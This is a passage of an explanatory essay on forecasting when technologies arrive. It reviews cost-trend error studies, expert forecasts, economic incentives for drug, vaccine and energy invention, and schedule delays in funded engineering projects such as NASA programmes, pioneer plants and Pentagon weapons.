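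Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. Each forecast used only the five most recent price changes and looked up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice what it predicts. One year's shock tended to continue into the next, so they added a correction. They chose its size to match the observed errors, which makes the close fit afterwards less impressive.

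Their forecast for solar modules shows what the method gives in practice. Modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, and the price had been falling at a rate of 0.10 a year since 1980. Seventeen years later, in 2030, the expected price is

$0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = $0.15

The corrected error formula gives about a two-thirds chance that the price will be between $0.05 and $0.42, and about a 5% chance that it will be no lower than in 2013. Even with a third of a century of data, the top of the two-thirds range is eight times the bottom.

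Nagy and colleagues had earlier made a similar forecast for electricity from household solar systems, using data up to 2009. They expected it to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an error of about a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, with about a factor of five.

These error estimates probably apply only to technologies that keep improving. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 cost records and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including petrol, crude oil and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They used each full record to decide, but a forecaster in an early year could not have known which technologies to leave out.

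Nuclear power is a particularly important omission. Farmer and Lafond mention that, for several decades, expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Even among the 53 technologies that remained, progress at horizons beyond 11 years was slightly slower than the trend implied, although there are few data for those horizons.

### Experts compared with trends

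People who know the engineering might foresee changes in a trend. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested this on six energy technologies with both expert forecasts and cost records. They applied Moore's and Wright's laws to the data available in various past years, then compared the resulting forecasts and the experts' forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

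The formulas' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the formulas' middle estimates were closer to it. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) also report, in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, that experts are often seriously overconfident about future costs and performance. Meng and colleagues found that experts' ranges for 2030 are again generally narrower than the formulas'.

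The formulas did better than the experts, but both underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies, together with social and market forces, changed the whole energy sector. If they are right, a stronger economic motive made costs fall faster than one would predict by extending the old trend.

*Clean technology cost projections*, a collection of forecasts for energy planning, reports that many cost projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries. But Gambhir and colleagues find that forecasters in the 2010s were too optimistic about nuclear costs, though too pessimistic about offshore wind costs. They suggest that both errors may have arisen partly because forecasters paid too little attention to policy, institutions and market growth.

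Meng and colleagues could compare the two methods only where a cost record existed. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* explains that experts are often the only source for an emerging technology. The result is therefore limited evidence about arrival forecasts, because many of them concern devices that nobody has yet sold.

### What sets the slope

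For a device without a price record, a forecaster would need another way to estimate how fast it will improve. Several researchers have looked for engineering properties that people can measure in advance.

Gambhir and colleagues cite work by McNerney and colleagues from 2011 that relates cost reductions to design complexity, meaning how far the parts of a technology depend on each other. A simple example shows why links between parts would slow progress. Suppose engineers try new versions of a part at random, and the present version is already better than 90% of the possibilities. If the part stands alone, one attempt in ten will improve it. If changing it also means changing two other parts that are equally good, and the engineers accept only a change that improves all three, one attempt in a thousand will succeed.

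The links also matter more as the technology gets better. When each part was only better than half of the possibilities, the chance that a random change would be an improvement was one in two for the separate part and one in eight for the linked parts. The difference has since grown from a factor of four to a factor of 100. These figures exaggerate the effect, because real engineers don't work at random and will accept a worse part if the whole machine improves. But a machine whose parts they can improve separately should still get cheaper faster.

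Unit size also seems to matter. Gambhir and colleagues describe studies that found higher learning rates for technologies with small units, such as solar modules, than for those with large units. A factory that makes millions of small units gets many more chances to try a change than a firm that builds one power station every few years.

In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues use these properties to make forecasts. In 2024, they asked experts to rate how complex each component was and how much makers had to adapt it to each customer, then converted the ratings into likely learning rates. When they tried this on solar panels, onshore wind turbines and concentrated solar power (which uses mirrors to collect heat), the forecast cost ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83% to 100%.

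That is encouraging because the experts rated the design, which they can judge, instead of future costs, which they predict badly. But the test covered only three technologies, and anyone rating a solar panel in 2024 already knew that panel prices had collapsed. A better test would use ratings made before the costs fell.

Patents offer another source of early evidence. Farmer and Lafond cite 2014 work by Benson and Magee that uses patent data to explain why some technologies improve faster than others. *Forecasting Technological Progress*, Lafond's review of about a decade of research on cost and performance trends, lists a 2020 paper by Magee and two other colleagues that presents a method for estimating improvement rates from patents. Explaining past differences is easier than predicting new ones, though, and patents reflect more than engineering. Schmookler found that railway patents rose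 and fell with investment, so a patent-based estimate may partly reflect how much people were already willing to spend.

### Technical history and market data

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether market data improve a forecast based on technical history. It uses 1,739,040 records of electronic components from the catalogues of two distributors, DigiKey and Mouser, to track 204 capabilities, each a measurable property of one kind of component, such as the clock speed of memory chips.

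The task was to predict which capabilities would advance in a given year. Each capability's frontier was the level that only the best 1% of a year's products reached, and it stayed where it was if later products were worse. A capability counted as advancing when its frontier improved by more than about 26% from one year with enough data to the next.

M'Hamdi and Jeong's simpler model used four measures of technical history: two of recent improvement, the time since the last advance, and the current level of the frontier. The larger model added twenty indicators drawn from the products on sale. These included the number of manufacturers making the best products, the growth in the number of products, the turnover among leading firms, and how far the second-placed firm was behind the leader. They tested both models on every year from 2005 to 2023, each time fitting them only to earlier years.

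The models were compared by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If each capability that advanced in a certain year is paired with each one that did not, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher probability to the one that advanced. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In 2009, for example, four capabilities advanced and 76 did not, which makes 304 pairs. The simpler model had an AUC of 0.539, so it ranked 164 of the pairs correctly. With the market indicators, the AUC fell to 0.283, with only 86 pairs ranked correctly, which is much worse than guessing.

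Across all years, adding the market indicators lowered the AUC by an average of 0.042 (95% interval 0.015 to 0.074), so the larger model put about four more pairs in every hundred in the wrong order. It did worse in 15 of the 19 years. Leaving out the two worst years, 2009 and 2016, reduced the average loss to 0.024. A more flexible statistical method gave similar results.

The larger model was also overconfident. When it gave probabilities between 20% and 30%, advances followed only 10.7% of the time. Its Brier score was worse than the simpler model's (0.105 versus 0.098).

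The simpler model, which used only technical history, did better than the one that included the market, but it still predicted poorly. Advances happened in 262 of the 2,393 cases, or about 11%. Forecasting 11% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.0975, slightly better than either model's. The comparison is a little unfair because that forecast requires knowing the overall frequency in advance, but it suggests that the four technical measures gave very little help in predicting the year of an advance.

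Market conditions may still be relevant despite the lower accuracy. A model with 24 inputs can easily fit chance patterns when it is trained on only 262 advances, and on as few as 55 cases for the earliest forecasts. Nagy and colleagues found the same problem with Nordhaus's formula. Adding twenty more technical measures instead might have reduced accuracy just as much. M'Hamdi and Jeong also point to missing data, which affected nearly a third of the market entries in 2016.

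The indicators are poor measures of economic motivation. The catalogues contained no usable prices or sales figures, so a component counted once whether it sold ten units or ten million. A firm deciding whether to develop a faster chip wants to know how many customers will buy it and how much they will pay. M'Hamdi and Jeong recognise this and propose collecting prices, orders and switching costs from dated documents.

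The division between technical and market measures is also unclear. The frontier is based on products already on sale, so it omits devices that worked in the laboratory but had no buyers. Demand has therefore influenced the four technical measures. Two of the twenty added indicators record advances in other capabilities of the same kind of component, which is arguably technical information. Because every product is electronic, the study cannot compare a field with strong demand to one with almost none.

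M'Hamdi and Jeong examined 29 capabilities closely and found that 49 of 63 periods of rapid improvement lasted only a single observed year. On average, the first year of an advance supplied 79% of the improvement over three years. Part of this pattern comes from their definition of the frontier, which can only stay level or rise, and they did not check how often smooth progress would produce a similar result. But if progress does come in jumps, a trend can describe a decade well and still give little idea of which year will bring the next improvement.

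They also found that for the typical capability, only about 1.5% of products were close to the frontier. A trend in the best components is therefore a poor guide to when most products will reach the same level.

### From a trend to an arrival date

So far, the forecasts have been about how much a technology will cost or how well it will perform in a certain year. An arrival forecast reverses the question and asks when the technology will reach the level it needs. Under Moore's law, if the cost today is *C* and the cost required is *L*, the wait is

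*t* = ln(*C*/*L*)/*μ*

where ln is the natural logarithm. The trend supplies *C* and *μ*, but *L* has to come from somewhere else.

Suppose that a device costs $1,000 and people will buy it widely once it is cheap enough, but the forecaster knows only that the price required is between $10 and $100. Farmer and Lafond's data give a rate of improvement of 0.10 for solar modules and 0.50 for transistors. At those rates the device would take the following times to reach each price:

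| Price required | At the solar rate (0.10) | At the transistor rate (0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 23 years | 4.6 years |
| $10 | 46 years | 9.2 years |
| Difference | 23 years | 4.6 years |

The same uncertainty about the required price produces a range of 23 years at one rate and less than five at the other. This assumes the trend continues perfectly. Random shocks and error in the slope would widen both ranges.

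Fast improvement also cancels shocks sooner. A typical yearly shock to transistor costs was 0.24, which about half a year of progress would cancel. The typical shock for solar modules was smaller, at 0.15, but cancelling it would take a year and a half. The contrast between these two technologies is unusually large. Across all 53 technologies, the size of the shocks rose almost in proportion to the rate of improvement, so a fast trend helps mainly by making uncertainty about the threshold matter less. This adds to Albright's explanation of why forecasts about computers did well, because a forecaster could misjudge how cheap a computer had to be by a factor of ten and still be only a few years out.

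The threshold may also move. Farmer and Lafond imagine a rival to solar modules that costs a third as much and never gets cheaper. If solar continues to improve at a rate of 0.10, it catches up in about 11 years. If the rival improves at 0.05, catching up takes 22 years. If the rival also improves at 0.10, solar never catches up, even though its own cost falls exactly as forecast.

Some thresholds come from engineering. The fuel calculation for the Rocket Belt shows how far its fuel consumption would have to fall before a person could carry enough for a half-hour flight. Other thresholds depend on what buyers will pay, which is harder to know before the product exists. For some goals, nobody has established a threshold. This affects forecasts based on AI time horizons, because someone still has to decide how long a task a model must complete for the technology to count as having arrived.

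Forecasters cannot use a known threshold to date a technology's arrival if the trend stops before reaching it. The cost of building coal power stations fell for much of the twentieth century, then began to rise around 1980. Even if it had kept falling, the cost of coal-fired electricity could have dropped only so far, because fuel makes up about 40% of it and the price of coal has shown no lasting decline in 150 years. Farmer and Lafond estimate that even a spectacular improvement in efficiency would only halve the amount of coal needed. With that improvement and free power stations, the electricity would still cost about a fifth of what it does now, so it would never fall to a tenth without cheaper coal.

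## Studies of what economic incentives do to invention

Sales and technical progress tend to rise together, as they did in computing, whichever causes the other. To isolate the effect of economic incentives, economists have looked for times when the expected return on an invention changed for reasons unrelated to engineering, such as an ageing population, a new vaccination policy or an oil crisis. If invention then changes too, the change in expected return is probably the cause. A forecaster also needs to know what kind of invention responds to incentives, because testing another version of a known vaccine is very different from finding one that nobody knows how to make.

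### An ageing population and new drugs

In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) studied drugs in the United States. A good drug creates much of its own market, so they could not just compare sales with the number of new drugs. Instead, they estimated how much people of each age spend on each kind of drug and held that pattern fixed, so that their measure of market size changed only with the number and income of people in each age group. As the baby boomers aged, the markets for young people's drugs shrank and those for middle-aged people's drugs grew.

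A 1% increase in the potential market for drugs, calculated from people's ages and incomes, led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs. It also led to 4% to 6% more new molecular entities, which contain an active ingredient never before sold in the country. Other data suggested that actual sales also rise by about 4% when the potential market grows by 1%, so the number of new drugs rises roughly in proportion to sales.

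New molecular entities responded most strongly to the market at the time of approval and five years later. Since research usually begins 10 to 15 years before approval, Acemoglu and Linn infer that companies respond to market changes 10 to 20 years before they happen. Companies can do this because ageing is unusually easy to predict, as anyone who will be 60 in 20 years is already 40.

This is the best evidence in the four studies that money can bring about something new, but it has two weaknesses. First, a new active ingredient may work much like an old one. Second, when Acemoglu and Linn allowed each of sixteen broad drug categories its own steady trend, the estimates stayed about the same size but mostly lost statistical significance. Populations age smoothly, so the effect of ageing is hard to distinguish from that of steady scientific progress in the same field.

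They also found no significant link between the size of the American market and drug patents, which firms usually file before testing a drug on people. They did find one when they measured the market across the industrialised countries five or ten years ahead. They call the weak patent results a puzzle and suggest that companies may respond to profit more in later stages of research than in earlier ones.

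### Vaccines on the shelf

*Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) examines those stages separately, using three American policies that made certain vaccines more profitable. In 1986 the government created a compensation fund that protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 it recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, began to pay for flu vaccination. Finkelstein found no sign that technical advances had prompted these policies. To account for the general growth of research, she compared the affected vaccines with vaccines against up to 26 other diseases.

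After a policy took effect, firms started 1.2 to 1.3 more clinical trials a year for each affected disease, compared with a rate of 0.5 in 1983–1986. The increase began after about a year, roughly the time a firm needs to set up a trial. Approvals did not change for the first six years, then rose by 0.3 to 0.4 a year. This delay makes sense because a vaccine takes seven to eight years on average to get from the start of trials to approval.

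Finkelstein found no significant rise in the earlier stages, animal tests and patent filings, even when she allowed for lags of up to ten years. She concludes that firms already had workable vaccines in reserve. People in the industry told her that firms routinely drop a vaccine after animal tests if it looks unprofitable, and nearly all the extra trials in the first three years came from firms that already sold a vaccine. At least about three-fifths of the increase was in combination vaccines, which combine separate vaccines against different diseases in one product. An earlier version of the study, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, describes clinical trials as the commercialisation of existing technology.

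The finding about early research is less certain than the one about trials. The main estimate for animal tests is an increase of 0.12 a year, but the 95% range runs from a fall of about 0.22 to a rise of 0.45. The average rate across all the diseases was 0.46, so a large increase remains possible. Every disease the policies affected already had a vaccine, so the study cannot show whether the same money would have produced a first vaccine.

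The two studies seem to disagree about how early in the research process incentives have an effect. Finkelstein suggests this is because the government may change its policy before an early-stage project reaches the market. A change of policy cannot reverse the ageing of a population, so drug companies could safely begin research much earlier. If this is right, the incentive to develop a distant technology depends on how long people expect the demand to last as well as on how large it is now.

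### Energy prices and patents

Popp (1999), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, tested how patenting responded to the oil crises of the 1970s. He sorted American patents into 22 energy technologies, such as solar power and the reuse of industrial waste heat, and measured each group as a share of all patents to account for changes in the general tendency to patent. In most groups, applications jumped during the crises. They followed the current price of energy more closely than past prices, which suggests a short lag. Popp's later review, *Lessons From Patents* (2003), lists the speed of the response as the first lesson of his research.

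The increase did not last as long as the high prices. Energy prices peaked in 1981, but patents in most of the groups Popp plotted had peaked in the late 1970s. He attributes this to diminishing returns, as inventors used up the easier ideas and further improvements became harder.

To test this, he estimated how useful existing knowledge was to inventors from how often new patents cited older ones. Both higher prices and more useful knowledge led to more patents, and the version Popp published in 2002 confirms both effects. Leaving knowledge out of the analysis made prices seem less important than they were. Mowery and Rosenberg had objected to studying demand or technical opportunity without the other, and this study measures both in the same data. But citations to a patent accumulate over many years, so a forecaster in 1975 could not have used them to see which fields were running out of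 ideas.

A patent count also doesn't show how new the inventions were. *Fueling the innovative process*, a study of car technology, describes earlier research on heating and cooling equipment, which found little evidence that energy prices changed the overall rate of technical progress. As prices rose, firms offered more of the efficient models, but these were already technically feasible and, like the shelved vaccines, had lacked a market.

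Higher prices may also fail to move inventors between fields. Dugoua and Gerarden (2023) found in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* that very few people hold patents in both clean and polluting energy technologies. They estimate that raising the price of natural gas enough to cover the damage from its carbon emissions would increase clean-energy patents by about a third in the medium run.

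### Cancer drugs that take too long to test

In cancer research, a longer path to a proven drug weakens the economic motive to develop it. To show that a drug prolongs life, researchers have to wait until enough patients have died. This takes much longer for patients with early cancer, or for healthy people taking a drug to prevent it, than for patients who are already very ill. The patent is running during this time, so a 20-year patent leaves the firm 15 years of protected sales if testing takes five years, but only five if testing takes 15 (ignoring any extension).

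In *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (2013; journal version 2015), Budish, Roin and Williams found that private research is tilted away from longer projects. They attribute this to fixed patent terms and firms' preference for quick results. As one remedy, they consider letting trials measure something that changes sooner than survival. This would shorten the engineering path and strengthen the economic motive without changing the biology or what patients would pay.

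*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, a study of cancer trials in poor countries, reports data that seem to contradict this. Companies mainly sponsored trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and patients with three of these four cancers survive much longer than those with stomach or liver cancer. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of survival time from that of market size. Breast and prostate cancer are common in rich countries, so a company might accept a longer trial to reach more customers.

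Money in this case mostly affects which drugs firms choose to test. It leads them to favour the projects nearest to completion, so a forecaster who looks only at demand for a treatment will expect slow projects to finish earlier than they do.

### Promising to buy what does not exist

If incentives mainly bring forward products that are nearly ready, can a large enough reward produce one that is not? The economist Michael Kremer proposed offering such a reward through an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist. Under a 2005 plan from the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, donors would promise about $3 billion for a vaccine against a disease such as malaria, paying $15 for each of the first 200 million courses. The maker would have to sell further courses at a low price. If nobody developed the vaccine, the donors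 would pay nothing.

In *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines*, Light (2005) explains why he served on the group that discussed the plan but refused to endorse it. He thinks a commitment works for vaccines that exist or are in late trials but is a slow and inefficient way to pay for discovery. Scientists had told him that the obstacles to vaccines for malaria and HIV might be insurmountable. He also feared that firms competing for the prize would keep their results secret, and that the commitment would take money from research grants.

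A rough calculation supports the distinction. Suppose firms value income 10% less for each year they must wait. To a firm starting trials of a vaccine with a 40% chance of approval in eight years, a $3 billion prize is worth about $560 million today. To a firm without a candidate, which gives itself a 2% chance of success in 20 years, the same prize is worth about $9 million. The prize would have to be nearly $190 billion to be worth $560 million to the second firm.

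Donors made the first such commitment in 2009, offering $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia and meningitis. Rich countries had used one vaccine of the required type since 2000, and manufacturers had already developed versions that covered more strains. The commitment could therefore help pay for more production and lower prices in poor countries, but it was a poor test of whether a prize can lead to a discovery.

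Malaria was further from a solution in 2005. The only vaccine candidate was, in Light's view, just marginally effective. GlaxoSmithKline had shelved it for about 15 years, and he credits direct funding of the trials, not the promise of future sales, with restarting its development. The World Health Organization recommended the vaccine for children in 2021. The delay fits his argument that long-term research funding was the better approach, though nobody knows what a $3 billion promise of sales would have achieved over the same period.

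Light is less reliable on the evidence for the other side. He correctly reports that Acemoglu and Linn found 4% to 6% more new drugs, then calls this a 4- to 6-fold increase and dismisses it as miraculous. Their result gives Kremer some support, since it suggests that a lasting market can draw companies into research many years ahead. But a one-off purchase is not a lasting market, as Light also objects.

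### Valuable technologies that people leave alone

People sometimes neglect a technology that is valuable and within reach. AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological change, calls this a resisted technological temptation. The obstacles include law, public opinion and professional norms.

One way to estimate the value forgone is to calculate what the missing technology would be worth each year. In 1985 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, listed what better vaccines might achieve, and experts considered a flu vaccine with 85% efficacy feasible. The best one available in 1993 managed 58%. Finkelstein values perfect protection of everyone in the target group at $31.9 billion a year. With 67% of them vaccinated, the better vaccine would have been worth

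0.27 × 0.67 × $31.9 billion = $5.8 billion a year

Firms would have received only a small part of this, because most of the benefit goes to people who avoid illness. For comparison, Medicare's decision to pay for flu vaccination raised expected revenue by just $98 million a year. A technology can be worth billions to society but offer only a modest return to the people who could develop it. In that case, its absence does not show that anyone turned down a large profit.

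The law can reduce that return further, as lawsuits over childhood vaccines did before the 1986 compensation fund. Expert opinion can also hold back a technology that people would pay for. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, attributes a ten-year delay in the development of penicillin largely to scepticism and misunderstanding. Alexander Fleming, who discovered it, insisted it was suitable only for infections on the surface of the body.

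### Bad first versions

While studying major inventions for AI Impacts, Korzekwa noticed that the first version almost always has little practical value. Penicillin fits this pattern, since the first apparatus for purifying it did not make enough to save the first patient. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable took a whole day to send a short message and failed after three weeks.

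His explanation is that inventors who want to reach a milestone concentrate on the one quality it requires and sacrifice the rest. To make a First World War bomber cross the ocean, for example, engineers had to give up what it could otherwise carry to increase its range. Aiming for a useful product straight away can slow inventors down. Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960 while his rivals were working on designs that had clearer practical uses but were much harder to get right.

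Improvement is often fast after that. The brightness of the most intense artificial light had doubled about every ten years before 1945, but after the laser was invented it doubled about every six months for more than 15 years. Surgeons were using lasers on eyes within 18 months of the invention.

If the pattern holds, sales to ordinary buyers cannot fund the first version of a device, because it is not yet worth buying. The money has to come from a state, a prize, a patron or an investor willing to wait, and most commercial money comes after someone has shown that the device works. Korzekwa's main exception is the atomic bomb. The American government wanted a usable weapon quickly and had very little of the necessary material, so its scientists solved many practical problems before they tested anything.

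He presents these patterns as impressions, and thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one of the four he describes is mostly wrong. Most of his cases came from a search for sudden jumps in performance, which may favour inventions with a dramatic first demonstration. It is also not always clear which version of an invention counts as the first. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was useful enough to pump water out of coal mines, but inventors had built nearly useless steam devices before it.

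### Money as a sign of a path

Investors tend to wait for proof before they fund a technology, so it is hard to show from past spending that economic motive matters. Suppose that 40 out of 100 proposed technologies have an engineering path, and that investors, who can judge this fairly well, fund 30 of those 40 but only 6 of the other 60. Suppose also that funding has no effect, and that 75% of technologies with a path arrive on time, compared with 10% of those without one.

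| | With a path | Without a path | Arrive on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 30 | 6 | 64% |
| Not funded | 10 | 54 | 20% |

In this example, the funded technologies succeed three times as often even though the funding had no effect. A researcher would discover that it had no effect only by comparing funded and unfunded technologies that both had an engineering path. Assuming no effect is extreme, since the drug and vaccine studies show that money does have one. But the same bias will exaggerate the effect of money wherever investors can recognise a promising design.

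The bias is less of a problem for forecasting. Heavy spending by well-informed investors is a useful sign that a path exists, even if the spending isn't what makes the technology arrive. It is a weaker sign when the investors know little about the engineering or are copying one another. A forecaster who has already examined the engineering should avoid counting the same evidence twice, because the investors may have relied on the same prototypes and measurements.

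### From more attempts to a date

Incentives clearly affect how many attempts people make and which problems they work on. None of the four studies scores a dated forecast, however.

Finkelstein's flu vaccine records allow a rough check of how well the number of attempts predicts a date. Firms started three trials in 1990 and 1991, and another four between 1993 and 1995. About 40% of vaccine trials lead to an approval, after seven to eight years on average. If the trials were independent, the first three gave a 78% chance of a new vaccine by about 1999, and all seven gave a 97% chance by about 2003.

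No new flu vaccine appeared by 1999. In June 2003 regulators approved a nasal spray, the first new flu vaccine since 1978, but only for people under 50, which excluded most Medicare patients. Someone forecasting from the number of trials would probably have been too early in predicting a new vaccine by 1999 but right in predicting one by 2003, as long as the forecast did not specify who could use it. In 1989 flu was just as common and a better vaccine would have been just as valuable, but the same method would have given no date because there had been no flu vaccine trials for at least seven years.

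## Schedules of funded engineering projects

When a government or company approves an engineering project, the project has a written plan and someone who has agreed to pay for it. These are not enough to fix a completion date, and the delays in such projects show how much error remains when a forecaster has both.

Funding can be unstable even after a project's budget is approved. The Aerospace Corporation (2008) lists unstable funding among the reasons for cost and schedule growth in American space projects, because their budgets need new approval every year while priorities change. Some of the delays below therefore come from officially funded projects waiting for money.

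### The readiness scale

NASA introduced technology readiness levels in the 1980s, and Kott and Perconti later used them to score forecasts. The table applies the definitions in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2007) to a hypothetical laser for sending data from a spacecraft to Earth.

| Level | Definition | The laser |
|---|---|---|
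| 1 | Basic principles observed | Physicists report that a new crystal emits an unusually narrow beam |
| 2 | Application formulated | An engineer proposes using it to send data from space |
| 3 | Proof of concept | A test shows that the beam can flicker fast enough to carry data |
| 4 | Components work in the laboratory | The crystal, lens and power supply work together on a bench |
| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | They also work in a cold vacuum chamber |
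| 6 | Prototype works in a relevant environment | A complete prototype sends data in the chamber |
| 7 | Prototype works in space | A prototype sends data from orbit |
| 8 | Actual system complete and qualified | The finished laser passes all its tests before launch |
| 9 | System proven in use | The laser sends data throughout a real mission |

The levels are ranks, and the time between them varies. The laser might go from level 3 to level 4 in a few months, then spend years at level 5 because its lens warps in the cold. A level also applies only to a particular use, so Hiram Maxim's steam engine would have ranked much lower in an aircraft than on the ground.

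### Readiness and delay at NASA

Dubos and colleagues used records from 28 NASA programmes that began at levels 4 to 8. They measured delay as a percentage of the time originally planned, so a programme that was planned for five years and took six would be 20% late.

| Level at the start | Average delay | Worst delay, from a fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 210% |
| 5 | 57% | 120% |
| 6 | 20% | 67% |
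| 7 | 19% | 38% |
| 8 | 7% | 21% |

Each level had only about six programmes, so the last column is a rough guide. At every level, at least one programme finished almost exactly on schedule. Dubos and colleagues were surprised to see this at levels 4 and 5, and suspected that the managers of those programmes had allowed extra time in their plans.

No programme finished much earlier than planned. Unlike the forecasts that Fye and colleagues studied, these plans were wrong in only one direction, so their errors are easier to correct.

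The levels in the table are averages for whole spacecraft, weighted by component cost and rounded down. If 95% of a spacecraft's cost goes on components at level 8 and 5% on a valve at level 3, the average is 7.75, which rounds down to level 7, where the typical delay was 19%. Dubos and colleagues argue that cheap components are unlikely to hold up a schedule. But a cheap valve can still delay a spacecraft if the spacecraft cannot fly without it and nobody knows how to make it work.

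### Pioneer plants

*Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, a RAND Corporation study by Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), covers a larger collection of projects. It draws on confidential records from 34 companies on 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants in North America, most of which used some technology for the first time on a commercial scale. The study mainly measured cost and output, not delay.

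Estimates made during research and development averaged only 49% of the plants' final cost, while the last and most detailed estimates averaged 93%. Outside factors such as inflation, new regulations, strikes and bad weather explained only about a quarter of the underestimate, though people in the industry often blamed them.

After removing these factors, Merrow and colleagues looked for what explained the remaining error in 106 estimates for 40 plants. Estimates tended to be less accurate when a larger share of a plant's cost went on commercially unproven technology (a correlation of −0.53). The amount of engineering still to be done was at least as important, with a correlation of −0.65 with accuracy.

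Their full formula predicts that a plant that uses only proven processes and is average in other respects will cost 18% more than an estimate made partway through engineering. The predicted overrun rises to 72% if the plant instead spends half its budget on unproven steps and its process is still in research and development.

The formula accounted for 83% of the variation in accuracy, but Merrow and colleagues fitted it to the same plants and warned against applying its exact numbers elsewhere. It is useful for forecasting because its inputs are available early in a project, before the money is spent. Merrow, Chapel and Worthing (1979), in *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies*, had already found that technological innovation was a main source of estimating errors in every type of system they examined.

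Cost overruns and delays are different but often occur together. Williamson reports that Peck and Scherer, in a 1962 study of weapons programmes, found a correlation of 0.57 between the two, so differences in cost overruns accounted for about a third of the variation in delays. The plant data therefore support the NASA result only indirectly.

Many plants also produced less than intended after they were finished. Of the 43 plants with production records, 22 failed to reach 85% of their intended output in the second six months after start-up, and ten produced less than half. According to *Prediction of Plant Startup Progress, Duration, and Lost Capacity* (1981), it was not unusual for plants with new processes to take six years to go from their first good product to regular full production. A forecast that correctly predicted when such a plant would open could therefore be six years too early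 about when it would supply the market.

### Weapons that start too soon

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has repeatedly warned against starting weapons programmes with immature technology. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes. Major programmes now take an average of more than 12 years from start to delivery of a capability. The headline of Military Times' *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) wrongly describes this total as a delay. The article does report an actual delay for the Navy's MQ-25 drone, which is two and a half years late for its first operational use.

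The Pentagon also has a fast track for programmes meant to take no more than five years. Of the 40 programmes that joined it between 2018 and 2025, 18 had immature technology. Some were below technology readiness level 3, according to Military Times, so nobody had yet shown that the basic idea worked. GAO found that nine programmes with several immature technologies had made limited progress on them, and that some programmes were leaving the fast track without a weapon ready for use.

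A five-year limit evidently does not ensure that an unproven technology will be ready in five years. But these counts are not enough to determine how much of the delay came from immature technology. That would require comparing the programmes with similar ones that began with mature technology.

The NASA records suggest that a project's duration can be estimated while its critical technologies are at an early stage, but that the range has to be very wide. In a 2007 statement that Dubos and colleagues quote, GAO said there was no way to estimate how long a satellite would take at that stage.

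### Correcting a planned date

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large projects overrun, recommends reference-class forecasting. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one that the frequencies of their outcomes can serve as a starting estimate. The forecaster finds out how far similar projects overran, then adds enough time to the plan to cover most of those overruns. The share to cover depends on how much risk of missing the new date the sponsor will accept.

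Suppose that engineers start work on a spacecraft in January 2027 and plan to finish in five years. Dubos and colleagues calculated how much time to add for a programme starting at level 6. Applying their formulas to level 4 as well gives these dates:

| | Start at level 6 | Start at level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | January 2032 | January 2032 |
| 50% chance of finishing by | July 2033 (30% added) | May 2036 (88% added) |
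| 80% chance of finishing by | February 2034 (43% added) | August 2038 (132% added) |
| 95% chance of finishing by | October 2034 (56% added) | September 2040 (174% added) |

Starting with less mature technology delays a project and makes its date harder to predict. The gap between the 50% and 95% dates is about 16 months at level 6 and more than four years at level 4.

These dates are less exact than they look. Dubos and colleagues assumed that delays follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, because they had too few programmes to determine the actual shape. Conrow (2011) later examined this assumption and others in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*. The fitted curve also gives an average delay of about 30% at level 6, but the actual average was 20%. Using 20% would bring the 50% date forward to January 2033.

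The choice of reference class can affect a schedule forecast as much as the arithmetic does. According to *Gas Plant Cost, Schedule Targeting Trails Industry Average*, published by the consultancy IPA, natural gas plants miss their schedule targets by nearly 30% on average, although the industry has built many of them. A planner who relied on NASA's record at level 8 would add only 7% to the schedule.

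A forecaster also has to know whether the plan already includes a correction. Merrow and colleagues warned that some companies had begun to use their results when preparing estimates, so applying the formula again would count the same risk twice.

### Why sponsors name early dates

A sponsor may name an early date because a quick project is easier to get approved. Economic motivation can therefore speed up a technology's arrival and still make the forecast of that arrival less accurate.

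The Pentagon's budget process adds to this pressure. GAO said in another 2026 report that officials often measure success by money spent instead of capability delivered. According to Legis1's summary of GAO's findings, programmes have to secure long-term funding before military leaders fully understand what they need. Officials then have a reason to award large contracts quickly, before the money goes to another programme. In its annual assessment, GAO also found programmes that had postponed important steps without changing their delivery dates.

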